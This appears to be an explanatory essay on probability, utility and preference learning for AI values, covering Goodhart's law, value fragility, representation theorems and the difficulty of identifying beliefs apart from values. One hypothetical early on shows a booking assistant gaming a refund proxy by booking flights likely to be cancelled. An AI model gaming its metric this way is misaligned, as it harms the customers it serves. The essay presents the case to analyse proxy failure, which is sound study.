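# Probability and preference learning in the design of an AI's values: whether they can be separated, and what each offers

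## Probability, utility and the dispute over an AI's values

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. The standard model represents the agent's beliefs as probabilities and its values as a utility function. For each act, the agent multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its utility and adds up the results, then picks the act with the highest total. Many researchers use the same model for advanced AI. One common reason, which *What is ambitious value learning?* gives among others, is that the model is a natural idealisation of reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained to collect as much reward as it can.

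Nobody knows how to write down the utility function such a system ought to have, or how to learn it reliably from people. Some researchers would respond by giving up all or part of the standard model, while others would keep it and treat the right values as one more thing the system is uncertain about. Their disagreement depends partly on whether beliefs and values can be separated at all, a question that can mean several things.

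### The standard model in one small decision

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Bets are one way to find a person's credences. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky imagines a ticket that pays $100 if fully self-driving cars are on sale by 2030 and nothing otherwise. He would not pay $80 for it, and he would not sell it for $20, so his credence is between 0.2 and 0.8.

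A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is by some standard. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter: doubling every utility, or adding five to each, changes no decision. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Karnofsky uses travel insurance as an example. A policy costs $10 and refunds a $500 fare, and the traveller thinks there is a 1% chance of needing it. If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the policy is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5 units and costs 10, so the traveller should not buy it.

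Suppose now, going beyond Karnofsky's case, that the traveller hears that the airline's pilots are voting on a strike. The 1% becomes a prior, the credence held before the evidence in question arrives. Bayes' rule gives the credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose such news comes before half of the trips that end in a claim and a tenth of those that do not. The traveller's new credence in a claim is (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 4.8%. The policy is now worth about 24 units, so the traveller should buy it.

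Another traveller might buy the same policy without hearing any news. If losing $500 would leave her unable to pay the rent, she may count the loss at three times its face value. The policy is then worth 15 units to her at the original 1% probability. Both travellers buy the policy, one because a belief changed and the other because of how much the loss would hurt her.

Preference learning tries to infer a utility function (in machine learning, usually called a "reward function") from what people choose, say or rate. A booking assistant that learned from purchases alone would struggle to tell these two travellers apart. Its designers might settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as the amount of refund money the assistant collects. The proxy would work for a while, as the assistant filed claims that customers had forgotten to make. Under stronger pressure to raise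 the figure, the assistant would start booking flights that were likely to be cancelled.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In the version that matters most for AI, optimising an imperfect proxy beyond some critical point lowers performance on the true objective (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*).

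### Why nobody has the utility function

Writing a value function by hand looks unpromising because small errors can do serious harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible arrangements. People rate the arrangement in which both trains go straight at 0.9, the two in which one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the one in which both turn and crash at 0. A learned value function could match the other three ratings but give the crash 1.0, and a strong optimiser would then choose the crash. The paper also proves that in any finite world where people rate some states above others but none as perfect, one wrong rating is enough for such a function to exist. Close agreement with people's ratings therefore doesn't rule out a function like this, though the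 result doesn't estimate how often training would produce one.

A proxy can also do damage by leaving something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to consider a world with two good things in it, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, and a slight gain if it began with 2 of each, so the harm depends on how good things were to start with. Neth argues from cases like this that a utility function broad enough to capture what people care about is too complicated to write down, while one narrow enough to write down goes wrong when an agent keeps maximising it.

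An older problem with learning the function from behaviour is that different functions can fit the same behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every act is then equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is worse when people can make mistakes. What a person does depends on what she wants and on how well she plans, so any reward function fits her behaviour under a suitable assumption about her planning. Preferring simpler explanations does not remove the problem, and neither would more observation, because their argument already assumes that the learner knows exactly how the person behaves. The learner also needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people want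 or where they make mistakes, and these cannot come from observation alone.

Companies that build language models usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a network called a reward model to predict the comparisons, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the comparisons only record which output somebody clicked in a particular context, and that these people often hold incompatible values. The reward model has to merge those values into a single score. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual training method merges them much as the Borda count does, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The scores can therefore shift merely because the sample contains many rewordings of one answer.

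### Two responses

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Stuart Armstrong notes that many suggestions for dealing with Goodhart's law look for another formalism instead of maximising expected utility. He argues that ordinary maximisation can work fine as long as the designers include all their uncertainty and knowledge in the calculation, and he illustrates this with a model of 1,005 variables that people might care about.

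The case for replacing utility maximisation starts from the idea that if a utility function is wrong in unknown places, and harder optimisation finds those places, then the instruction to maximise is itself the danger. Cross and colleagues take their results to favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of acts rather than always taking the top one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, would limit the agent's capability. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective causes catastrophe while random behaviour stays safe, and they prove that the right limit on capability both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Because the correct utility function is so hard to find, the essay sequence *Value Learning*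 re-examines the arguments for using utility functions at all.

Other doubts concern the probabilities. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that Bayesian methods often need realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses a learner considers, to offer strong guarantees. An AI is a small part of the world it reasons about, so its hypotheses will be simpler than the world. The essay also questions why maximising a weighted average of imperfect utility functions should be any safer than maximising one of them. It claims only that the case for relying on expected utility is unclear, not that expected utility should be rejected.

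Those who keep the standard model add value uncertainty, a probability distribution over which utility function is right. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) describes such an agent and traces the design to Nick Bostrom and Daniel Dewey. The agent might be 3% confident in utility function U1 and 17% confident in U2, with the rest spread over other candidates. It acts on the weighted average 0.03U1 + 0.17U2 + … and adjusts the weights as it learns.

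The insurance case shows the benefit of this. Suppose the booking assistant gives 70% to the hypothesis that its customer values the $500 at face value and 30% to the hypothesis that she values it at three times that, with the premium counting as 10 units under both. Before any news of a strike, the policy is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 8 units, so the assistant would decline it. But it could ask her first. Her answer has a 30% chance of leading it to buy, for a gain of 5 units, so asking is worth up to 1.5 units. An assistant that was certain of its proxy would assign no value to asking. Assistance games, in which a person knows the objective and the machine has to learn it, are based on the same idea.

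The argument for this response is hard to fault in the ideal case. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* argues that if the agent could capture all the available information about its goals in one ideal distribution, maximising over that distribution would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge allowed. The report also acknowledges that the prior is difficult to specify and that updating it is computationally hard. Much of the dispute is about how far a prior that people could build would fall short of the ideal, and how much damage the shortfall would do under strong optimisation.

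### What probabilities and preferences each supply

Probabilities come with a rule for revising them, as in the example of the strike news, and they let an agent work out how much further information is worth, as in the example of the assistant's question. People can also check them against events. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Karnofsky reports that most people start out badly overconfident and become calibrated fairly quickly with training. But even perfect probabilities would not give an agent any goals. Preference learning is supposed to supply the goals and the rates of trade-off between them, such as how much beauty to give up for a unit of happiness, or how many dollars an avoided delay is worth. These rates are harder to check, because no later event shows that one was mistaken in the way that a dry day counts against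 a confident forecast of rain. Karnofsky calls the valuing of outcomes the least practical part of the approach.

### Four questions about separation

People who ask whether beliefs and values "can be separated" may be asking any of four questions. The division is this report's own, as the literature has no standard one.

The dispute may be about whether probability can be defined without mentioning preferences. Karnofsky's example of a $100 ticket measures a person's credence by what they would pay for the ticket, and willingness to pay is a preference. A representation theorem proves that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. Neth notes that some of these theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, take probabilities as given, while those of Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey derive them from preferences.

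The question may instead be whether an observer can work out both beliefs and values from behaviour. The example of the two insured travellers shows that one purchase can have two different explanations. In Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the person's planning is also unknown.

Engineers are more likely to ask whether a system can keep probability and utility in separate parts. Petersen describes "utility agents", which have a state estimator that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and a utility function that scores those worlds. If the utility function favored worlds with more paperclips, the agent would gain nothing by taping a photograph of paperclips over its camera, because the function scores the world the agent believes in, not the picture. Petersen doubts that the two parts stay fully separate, because no system can track every detail of the world, and which details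 are relevant enough to represent depends on the system's goals.

The last question, reliance, is whether people can safely use one half while the other remains unsolved. Karnofsky hopes they can do this in political argument. If both sides of a debate over a spending bill gave probabilities for its effects and separately stated how they valued those effects, events could settle the factual part while the disagreement over values stayed open.

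An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A program can store its probabilities and utilities in separate files, yet someone who sees only its purchases may be unable to reconstruct either. A person can learn to give calibrated forecasts even if her mind does not keep the two separate. Weather forecasts would be just as useful if philosophers proved that probability makes no sense without preference. Value uncertainty depends most on recovery, because the weights on U1 and U2 can change only if something people do or say counts as evidence for one over the other.

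## Whether probability can be defined without preferences

Since bets can reveal credences, some philosophers conclude that a credence is just a pattern in someone's preferences. Others think that people believe things to different degrees whether or not they bet, and that the rules of probability come from what it takes to reason well. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* makes the same division among methods of measuring belief, separating decision-theoretic methods, which use choices, from epistemic methods, which use only relations between beliefs.

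### Probability from bets and prizes

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti gave the simplest betting definition in the 1930s. A person's probability for rain is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. De Finetti showed that if her prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer her bets that together are certain to lose her money. Suppose she prices a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain at 60 cents each. The bookmaker sells her both for $1.20, exactly one pays $1, and she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The definition assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains, and however many dollars she already has.

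The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had avoided this assumption in 1926 by measuring utility before probability. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains his method. Ramsey first looks for a proposition that a person doesn't care about and thinks is as likely to be true as false, such as that the number of stars is even. She thinks it equally likely to be true or false if she prefers dinner to nothing but is indifferent between "dinner if even, nothing if odd" and "nothing if even, dinner if odd". If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and dinner has a utility of 1, then a lunch she likes exactly as much as the gamble on dinner has a utility of ½. A coffee she likes exactly as much as the same gamble with lunch as the prize has a utility of ¼.

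Ramsey can now measure her credence in any event E. He finds a medium prize m that she values, for certain, exactly as much as a bet that gives her the best prize b if E happens and the worst prize w if it does not. Then

P(E) = (U(m) − U(w)) / (U(b) − U(w))

If she values a guaranteed coffee as much as a dinner she gets only if it rains, her credence in rain is ¼. The ratio must be the same whichever prizes Ramsey uses, and he adds this as an axiom. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, point out that the axiom amounts to assuming that her choices already fit the expected-utility formula.

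The American statistician Leonard Savage worked in the opposite order in 1954 and derived probability first. In his system an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and a person has preferences between acts. His main axioms, in words, are these:

- She can rank any two acts, and her rankings never go round in a circle.
- If two acts have the same result in some states, those states make no difference to her choice between them.
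- She ranks any two prizes the same way, whichever event she supposes to have happened.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- She prefers at least one prize to another.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into finitely many pieces so small that changing the result on any one of them would not reverse her preference.

A seventh axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible consequences. Savage proved that preferences satisfying all seven axioms fix a single probability function, given his assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state.

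His central idea is that people put the better prize on the event they consider more probable. If she would rather have a free dinner depend on rain than on a train strike, she thinks rain is more likely. To put a number on her credence, we can compare rain with the results of ten coin tosses. Suppose she regards all 1,024 possible results as equally likely. If she would rather have the dinner depend on rain than on getting one of 256 chosen results, but would prefer 257 chosen results to rain, her credence in rain is between 0.250 and 0.251.

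To derive utilities as well as probabilities, Savage needs acts that lead to the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu object that many such acts are impossible, since nobody can arrive by plane in a state where the airline has cancelled the flight. Deriving probabilities alone requires only two prizes, one better than the other, that a person could receive in any state. An observer could work out her probabilities while knowing almost nothing about what she wants, provided that the better prize is worth the same to her in every state.

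### Does the theorem describe real beliefs?

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, deny that any theorem of this kind can establish what credences are. One could describe a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, and the description would fit what the machine does without being true. Savage's theorem likewise shows only that a person chooses as some expected-utility maximiser would, not that she has that maximiser's beliefs. If Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow kept his old preferences, the theorem would still assign him his old probabilities.

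Defining credence by the theorem therefore also requires the claim that the theorem's probabilities are the person's real credences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this claim fails whether it is meant empirically or as a definition.

As an empirical claim, it conflicts with how people choose. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. The economist Maurice Allais found a more exact conflict. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × U($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function allows both.

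If the claim is a definition, such evidence cannot refute it, but the definition is of little use. Most people break the axioms, so they would have no credences at all. Anyone who did satisfy the axioms would maximise expected utility by definition, so advising her to do so would be pointless.

Preferences can also be represented with numbers that aren't probabilities. For example, replacing every probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8. The new numbers break the rules of probability but keep every event in the same order, so they fit the same preferences under a suitably altered decision rule. Zynda (2000) drew attention to this possibility in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. One response is that only the order of the events is real. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because people find some things *much* more likely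 than others, and the difference affects how long they deliberate.

Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, proposes a way to avoid the problem of irrational people. He keeps Savage's idea that a person prefers to stake the better prize on the more probable event, but drops the assumption that she maximises expected utility. Someone who chooses as Allais described can still put a single fixed prize on the event she finds more likely, and under Neth's axioms her comparisons of this kind determine a unique probability function, even if she can't compare most options. The method also works for an agent that distinguishes only two outcomes, good and bad, whereas Ramsey's method needs a prize of intermediate value. Because Neth doesn't assume that people maximise expected utility, advising them to do so is meaningful again.

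This is a good answer to the evidence about human choices, but it does not show that beliefs *are* preferences. Neth is mostly neutral on that, though he leans towards the view that comparative judgements are psychologically real and the numbers are a way of talking about them. Comparisons can also express more than Meacham and Weisberg's objection suggests. Suppose two events cannot both happen, and each is as likely as a strike. If rain is as likely as one or the other happening, then rain is twice as likely as a strike. On this view, 1/(1 − p) − 2 looks like an awkward scale for the same beliefs, like recording lengths by their logarithms.

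### Probability without prizes

If "more likely than" is a real judgement, we may not need bets to study it. De Finetti also proposed rules for comparing likelihoods directly. A certainty is at least as likely as anything else, and anything else is at least as likely as an impossibility. If A is more likely than B, and C cannot occur together with either, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C". Meacham and Weisberg find these rules more plausible than the preference axioms from which others try to derive them.

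The physicist Richard Cox took a different approach in 1946. He supposed that the plausibility of a statement, given some information, is a single real number, and asked how such numbers must combine if they are to respect logic. He assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. He also assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and on how plausible A is given B. Call this second dependence F. Since "A and B and C" means the same however one groups it, F must satisfy

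F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is smooth enough and increases with each input, one can relabel the plausibilities so that F becomes ordinary multiplication. The assumption about "not A" then leads to the rule that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. The argument uses no bets or prizes. Its weak points are that it assumes one number can represent a state of belief and that it needs a rich supply of statements. In 1999 the computer scientist Joseph Halpern constructed a finite example that met Cox's basic conditions but that no relabelling could turn into probabilities.

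Accuracy arguments start from the idea that credences should be close to the truth. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 to score a forecast by its squared distance from what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7 and she reports x. Her expected score is

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)²

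The squared term is smallest when x = 0.7, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 0.7, and 0.25 if she reports 0.5 or 0.9. For any credence p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (x − p)², so her best report is p whether she hopes for rain or dreads it.

This calculation assumes that she has a probability to average with, but the accuracy argument for obeying the rules of probability does not. If it rains, the person who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain gets scores of 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, and the total is the same if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.50 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments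 for Epistemic Norms* traces the reasoning to decision theory's principle of dominance, that people should not choose an act when another does better in every state.

So the argument does need a standard of better and worse, though only for beliefs, and the result depends on which standard is used. If the score were the plain distance |1 − x| or |x|, the forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would do best by reporting 1. If it were the cube of that distance, she would do best by reporting about 0.60. A score is "strictly proper" if reporting one's actual credence is always uniquely best, and most writers on the subject now assume a score of this kind. A critic can fairly ask whether these writers chose such scores because the scores measure accuracy or because they lead to the desired conclusion.

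Cox and Joyce both start with numbers that stand for beliefs and argue for rules those numbers should obey. They leave open what makes someone's credence 0.7 rather than 0.6. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, adds that Joyce's argument doesn't connect a person's probabilities to her actions. He would derive how she ought to rank her options from the probabilities that accuracy supports, whereas Ramsey and Savage derived probabilities from preferences.

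### Probability as a measure of caring

A more radical proposal is that probabilities are a kind of value. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* Wei Dai, a computer scientist, treats probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers what the weights could mean before anyone has observed anything. Perhaps only one world is real and the weights are beliefs about which one, but then it seems arbitrary which world is real, and we are very lucky that it contains life. Perhaps all the worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in, but before any observation we have no reason to favour one over another, yet the weights cannot all be equal. Or perhaps some worlds are more real than others, for reasons nobody knows.

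Dai leans towards a fourth option, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much a person cares about each. Expected utility still multiplies each world's weight by its utility, so the arithmetic stays the same. The starting weights look arbitrary on every interpretation, but he thinks this may be less of a problem if they are values, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this interpretation adds another hard problem to the unsolved problems about values.

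A commenter objected that if nothing makes one set of weights correct, people could indulge in wishful thinking by caring only about the worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people don't choose what they care about, just as they don't adjust their utility function until everything has infinite utility. He asked whether someone who became convinced that every possible world is real would start putting all her money into lottery tickets. If she wouldn't, she already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. Dai's answer explains why few people would adopt the wishful weights, but it gives no reason to call someone who did adopt them mistaken.

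The caring interpretation is more constrained in quantum physics. On the Everett interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that someone who accepts this has no uncertainty about what will happen. This person still has to decide how much weight to give each of her future selves, and Greaves interprets the probabilities as how much she cares about each one. The theory itself supplies these weights, through the squared amplitudes in the quantum state, whereas Dai's possible worlds have no comparable physical quantity.

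### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, finds problems with two ways of defining probability. The first uses a formal prior such as Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. But the program's length depends on the programming language, and in a strange enough language, a very short program can express the hypothesis that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi has more sympathy for the second, betting odds, but the bets people prefer also depend on how much the payout is worth to them in each outcome. Someone may think hyperinflation quite likely and still prefer a dollar if it doesn't happen to ten dollars if it does, because ten dollars would then buy almost nothing.

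His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. The question is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Suppose she can take a bet at every waking that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. On heads she wins $2 once, and on tails she loses $1 twice, so her expected total is ½ × $2 − ½ × $2 = $0. She is therefore indifferent to betting on heads at 2 to 1 odds, which imply a probability of 1/3 for heads.

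Now pay her in chocolate. At each waking she can choose a chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a chocolate if a random number generator, with a fresh draw each time, comes up with a number below p. Her probability for heads is the p at which she is indifferent. Betting on heads gives her one chocolate with probability ½. What the generator is worth depends on how much a second chocolate adds when she has forgotten the first. Call this v, where 1 means as much as the first and 0 means nothing. She is indifferent when

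½p + ½[2p(1 − p) + p²(1 + v)] = ½

which simplifies to 3p − (1 − v)p² = 1. If the second chocolate counts in full, p is 1/3. If it counts for nothing, p is about 0.382. Matolcsi himself thinks that two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but less than twice as good, which puts his answer in between (0.354 if v is ½). A question about a coin now depends on what somebody thinks about repeated pleasures.

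He tries to repair the definition by using a prize whose value nothing on Earth affects, a happy planet appearing far away. This solves the hyperinflation problem and returns Sleeping Beauty's probability to 1/3. It fails when the question is whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it.

Matolcsi would keep probabilities for ordinary questions, such as whether it will rain, whether there will be hyperinflation, or when human-level AI will arrive. He regards them as a useful abstraction for these questions, assuming the world is material and not a simulation. When asked about simulations or the supernatural, he declines to give a number and asks what decision is at stake.

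Several commenters on the essay thought Matolcsi had found problems with bets and blamed them on probability. One argued that how likely something is and how to win a hypothetical bet on it are different ideas, even where the numbers agree. Another pointed out that he assumes there is always one set of odds at which a person is indifferent, which rules out imprecise credences without argument. Somebody might buy a ticket on rain at any price below 30 cents, sell it at any price above 50, and have no view about the prices in between. The same commenter thought "caring" was the wrong word for a weight that evidence and logic do not settle. He expects the sun to rise because he finds the norms behind induction convincing, and he doesn't care more about worlds with sunrises.

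The figure of 0.382 requires two wakings that feel exactly alike. One commenter argued that quantum physics makes this impossible for a human being, and that if the experiences differ even slightly, two chocolates count double and the answer returns to 1/3. This objection would not apply to a mind that runs as software, because an operator could start it twice from the same saved state.

Another problem with using the example against probability is that every calculation in it starts by giving the coin a probability of ½, and no odds could be calculated without that figure. The odds differ because of how often Beauty collects the prize and how much she values collecting it again, so the example counts against inferring credences directly from bets. It doesn't settle what she should believe when she wakes, which philosophers still dispute.

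Matolcsi's case is stronger for the simulation question. Nobody has a record of similar cases to check an answer against, and it is hard to find a prize whose value doesn't depend on the answer. The answer then depends almost entirely on the starting weights, and people don't agree on Dai's question of where those weights come from.

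## Whether behaviour reveals beliefs and values separately

Even if people have credences and utilities, however philosophers define them, an observer may be unable to recover each one separately from people's choices, because people act on the product of the two.

Two hypothetical billionaires, April and Autumn, both used to pay for malaria prevention. Each thought that research on making AI safe had a 0.01% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. They therefore expected the research to save 1 million lives, fewer than malaria prevention would. Now both pay for the research instead. April now thinks it has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.01%, but moral arguments about future generations have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 10 trillion lives. Each now expects the research to save a billion lives. Their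 donations are the same, although April changed her mind about a fact and Autumn about a value.

Someone could test them by offering each a ticket that pays $1 if the research works. April should pay up to 10 cents for it, and Autumn only a hundredth of a cent. But this assumes a dollar is worth the same to Autumn whether or not the research works. If a dollar were worth about 1,100 times as much to her if the research worked than if it failed, she would also pay 10 cents.

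### The rescaling result

Economists call this the identification problem, and the proof is short. Let a person have credence pᵢ in each state of the world i, and let uᵢ(x) be the utility of prize x in that state. Choose any positive weight wᵢ for each state. Multiply each credence by its weight, then divide by the total W = Σ wᵢpᵢ so that the new credences add up to 1. Finally, divide the utilities in each state by that state's weight:

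qᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / W  and  vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) / wᵢ

If an act brings prize xᵢ in state i, its new expected utility is

Σ qᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) = (1/W) Σ pᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

The weights cancel. Every act's expected utility changes by the same factor, 1/W, so the person ranks all her options exactly as before.

Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, and x units of some prize have a utility of x to her in either. Multiplying the credences by weights of 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, and dividing the utilities by the same weights, gives credences of 0.8 and 0.2, with utilities of 0.625x in rain and 2.5x in dry weather. An act that brings 10 units in rain and 4 in dry weather is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on the first description and 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 7 on the second. The two descriptions also agree on the expected utility of every other act.

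Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, concludes that even a complete record of a person's preferences between acts would not be enough to identify her credences. Any credences that give every state a nonzero probability will fit those preferences when combined with suitable utilities.

According to an older view among theorists, it isn't really a problem if two different combinations of beliefs and values fit the same behaviour, because both predict the same choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people want to know beliefs for reasons besides predicting choices. For example, an investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to guide her own investment, without caring whether the expert will buy a house.

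Values raise the same issue. Suppose an assistant has a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 0.2, and it must choose for a person between 6 units of the prize if it rains and 1 unit if it stays dry. If her utility per unit is x in both states, the rain option is worth 0.2 × 6x = 1.2x and the dry option 0.8 × 1x = 0.8x. If her utility per unit is 0.625x in rain and 2.5x in dry weather, the rain option is worth 0.75x and the dry option 2x. The assistant would choose the rain option in the first case and the dry option in the second, but her past bets could not show it which case was right. An assistant that only imitated her would avoid this problem, but it could not use its better forecast.

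### Why Savage found a single answer

The uniqueness of Savage's probability function depends on his assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state, so it does not contradict the rescaling result. In the weather example, only the 50–50 description of the person satisfies this assumption. If we allow state-dependent utilities, where the same prize is worth different amounts in different states, the other descriptions are possible again.

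We cannot use Savage's axioms to test whether his assumption is true. The axioms require a person to rank prizes the same way whatever the weather, but she also does this under the 80–20 description, since 0.625x and 2.5x both rise with x. State-independent *preferences* guarantee, as Tsakas puts it, that a description with state-independent *utilities* exists, but they don't guarantee that it is the correct one.

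The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this objection in letters to Savage, using the example of a gravely ill man. In Tsakas's version, a neurological disease has paralysed the man, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that would leave her $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery must be 0.9. But she might value money more if he recovers, because they could spend it together. If it is worth twice as much to her then, the same indifference implies a credence of about 0.82. Savage admitted that the problem was serious and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

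Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an experimenter pays the forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.7 according to her Brier score. If money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, she does best by reporting about 0.82. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) explains that nearly all the standard methods share this weakness because they ask a person to choose from a menu of acts, and the rescaling result covers all such choices.

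### Other evidence about beliefs

Economists have looked for further evidence that would separate the two descriptions. Some proposals ask people for hypothetical choices, such as what they would prefer if the states had given probabilities. Others let a person influence which state occurs, and infer her values from which states she tries to make more likely. Jay Lu's method is to give people different information and observe how often their choices change. Edi Karni proposed raising the stakes until differences in the value of money between states no longer matter, which would be very expensive unless the stakes were imaginary.

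Tsakas prefers to introduce a fact that the person doesn't care about. Suppose the paralysed man is in a trial of a new drug, and his wife knows he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he took. An observer can therefore offer her a choice between a ticket that pays if he took the drug and recovered and one that pays if he took the placebo and recovered. Whatever money is worth to her if he recovers, it is worth the same whichever ticket pays.

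Suppose such choices show that, if he recovers, she would put 20% on his having taken the placebo, and that, if he does not, she would put 60% on it. Her overall credence in the placebo is 50%, so her credence q in his recovery must satisfy

0.2q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.5

which gives q = 0.25. Her credence that he recovers *and* took the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Dividing by 0.5 gives 10% as her credence that he recovers if he took the placebo, which is what she would have believed without any trial.

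The method needs a drug that she thinks affects the chance of recovery, and it fails if the drug has side effects that she would mind even after recovering. Tsakas compares it to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. If no trial is under way, the observer could tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are random. Once her credences are known, her ordinary choices also determine her utilities.

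A less ambitious test needs only one extra question. Tsakas imagines a Democrat who has reported how likely her party's candidate is to win, in return for a chance at a prize. The experimenter then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. In the first, she gets either both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, or neither. In the second, she gets exactly one of the two. If she prefers the first, she values the prize more when her candidate is likelier to win, so her report was too high. If she prefers the second, her report was too low. Her choice doesn't show how large the error was.

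All these methods still need an assumption about what the person does not care about. They are much easier to apply to an event that comes with a known trial or a coin toss than to everything a person believes.

### Jeffrey's theory

Savage separates states, acts and consequences, and gives utility only to consequences. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, doubts that anyone can separate the three in principle. Savage gives a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. But a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks these are.

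The philosopher Richard Jeffrey accordingly gave probability and value to the same things, namely propositions such as "I swim with friends". The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

If a swim without cramp is worth 10, a swim with cramp is worth −20, and the probability of cramp is 10%, the swim is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, describes this quantity as "news value". The news that one is going swimming becomes less welcome as cramp becomes more likely.

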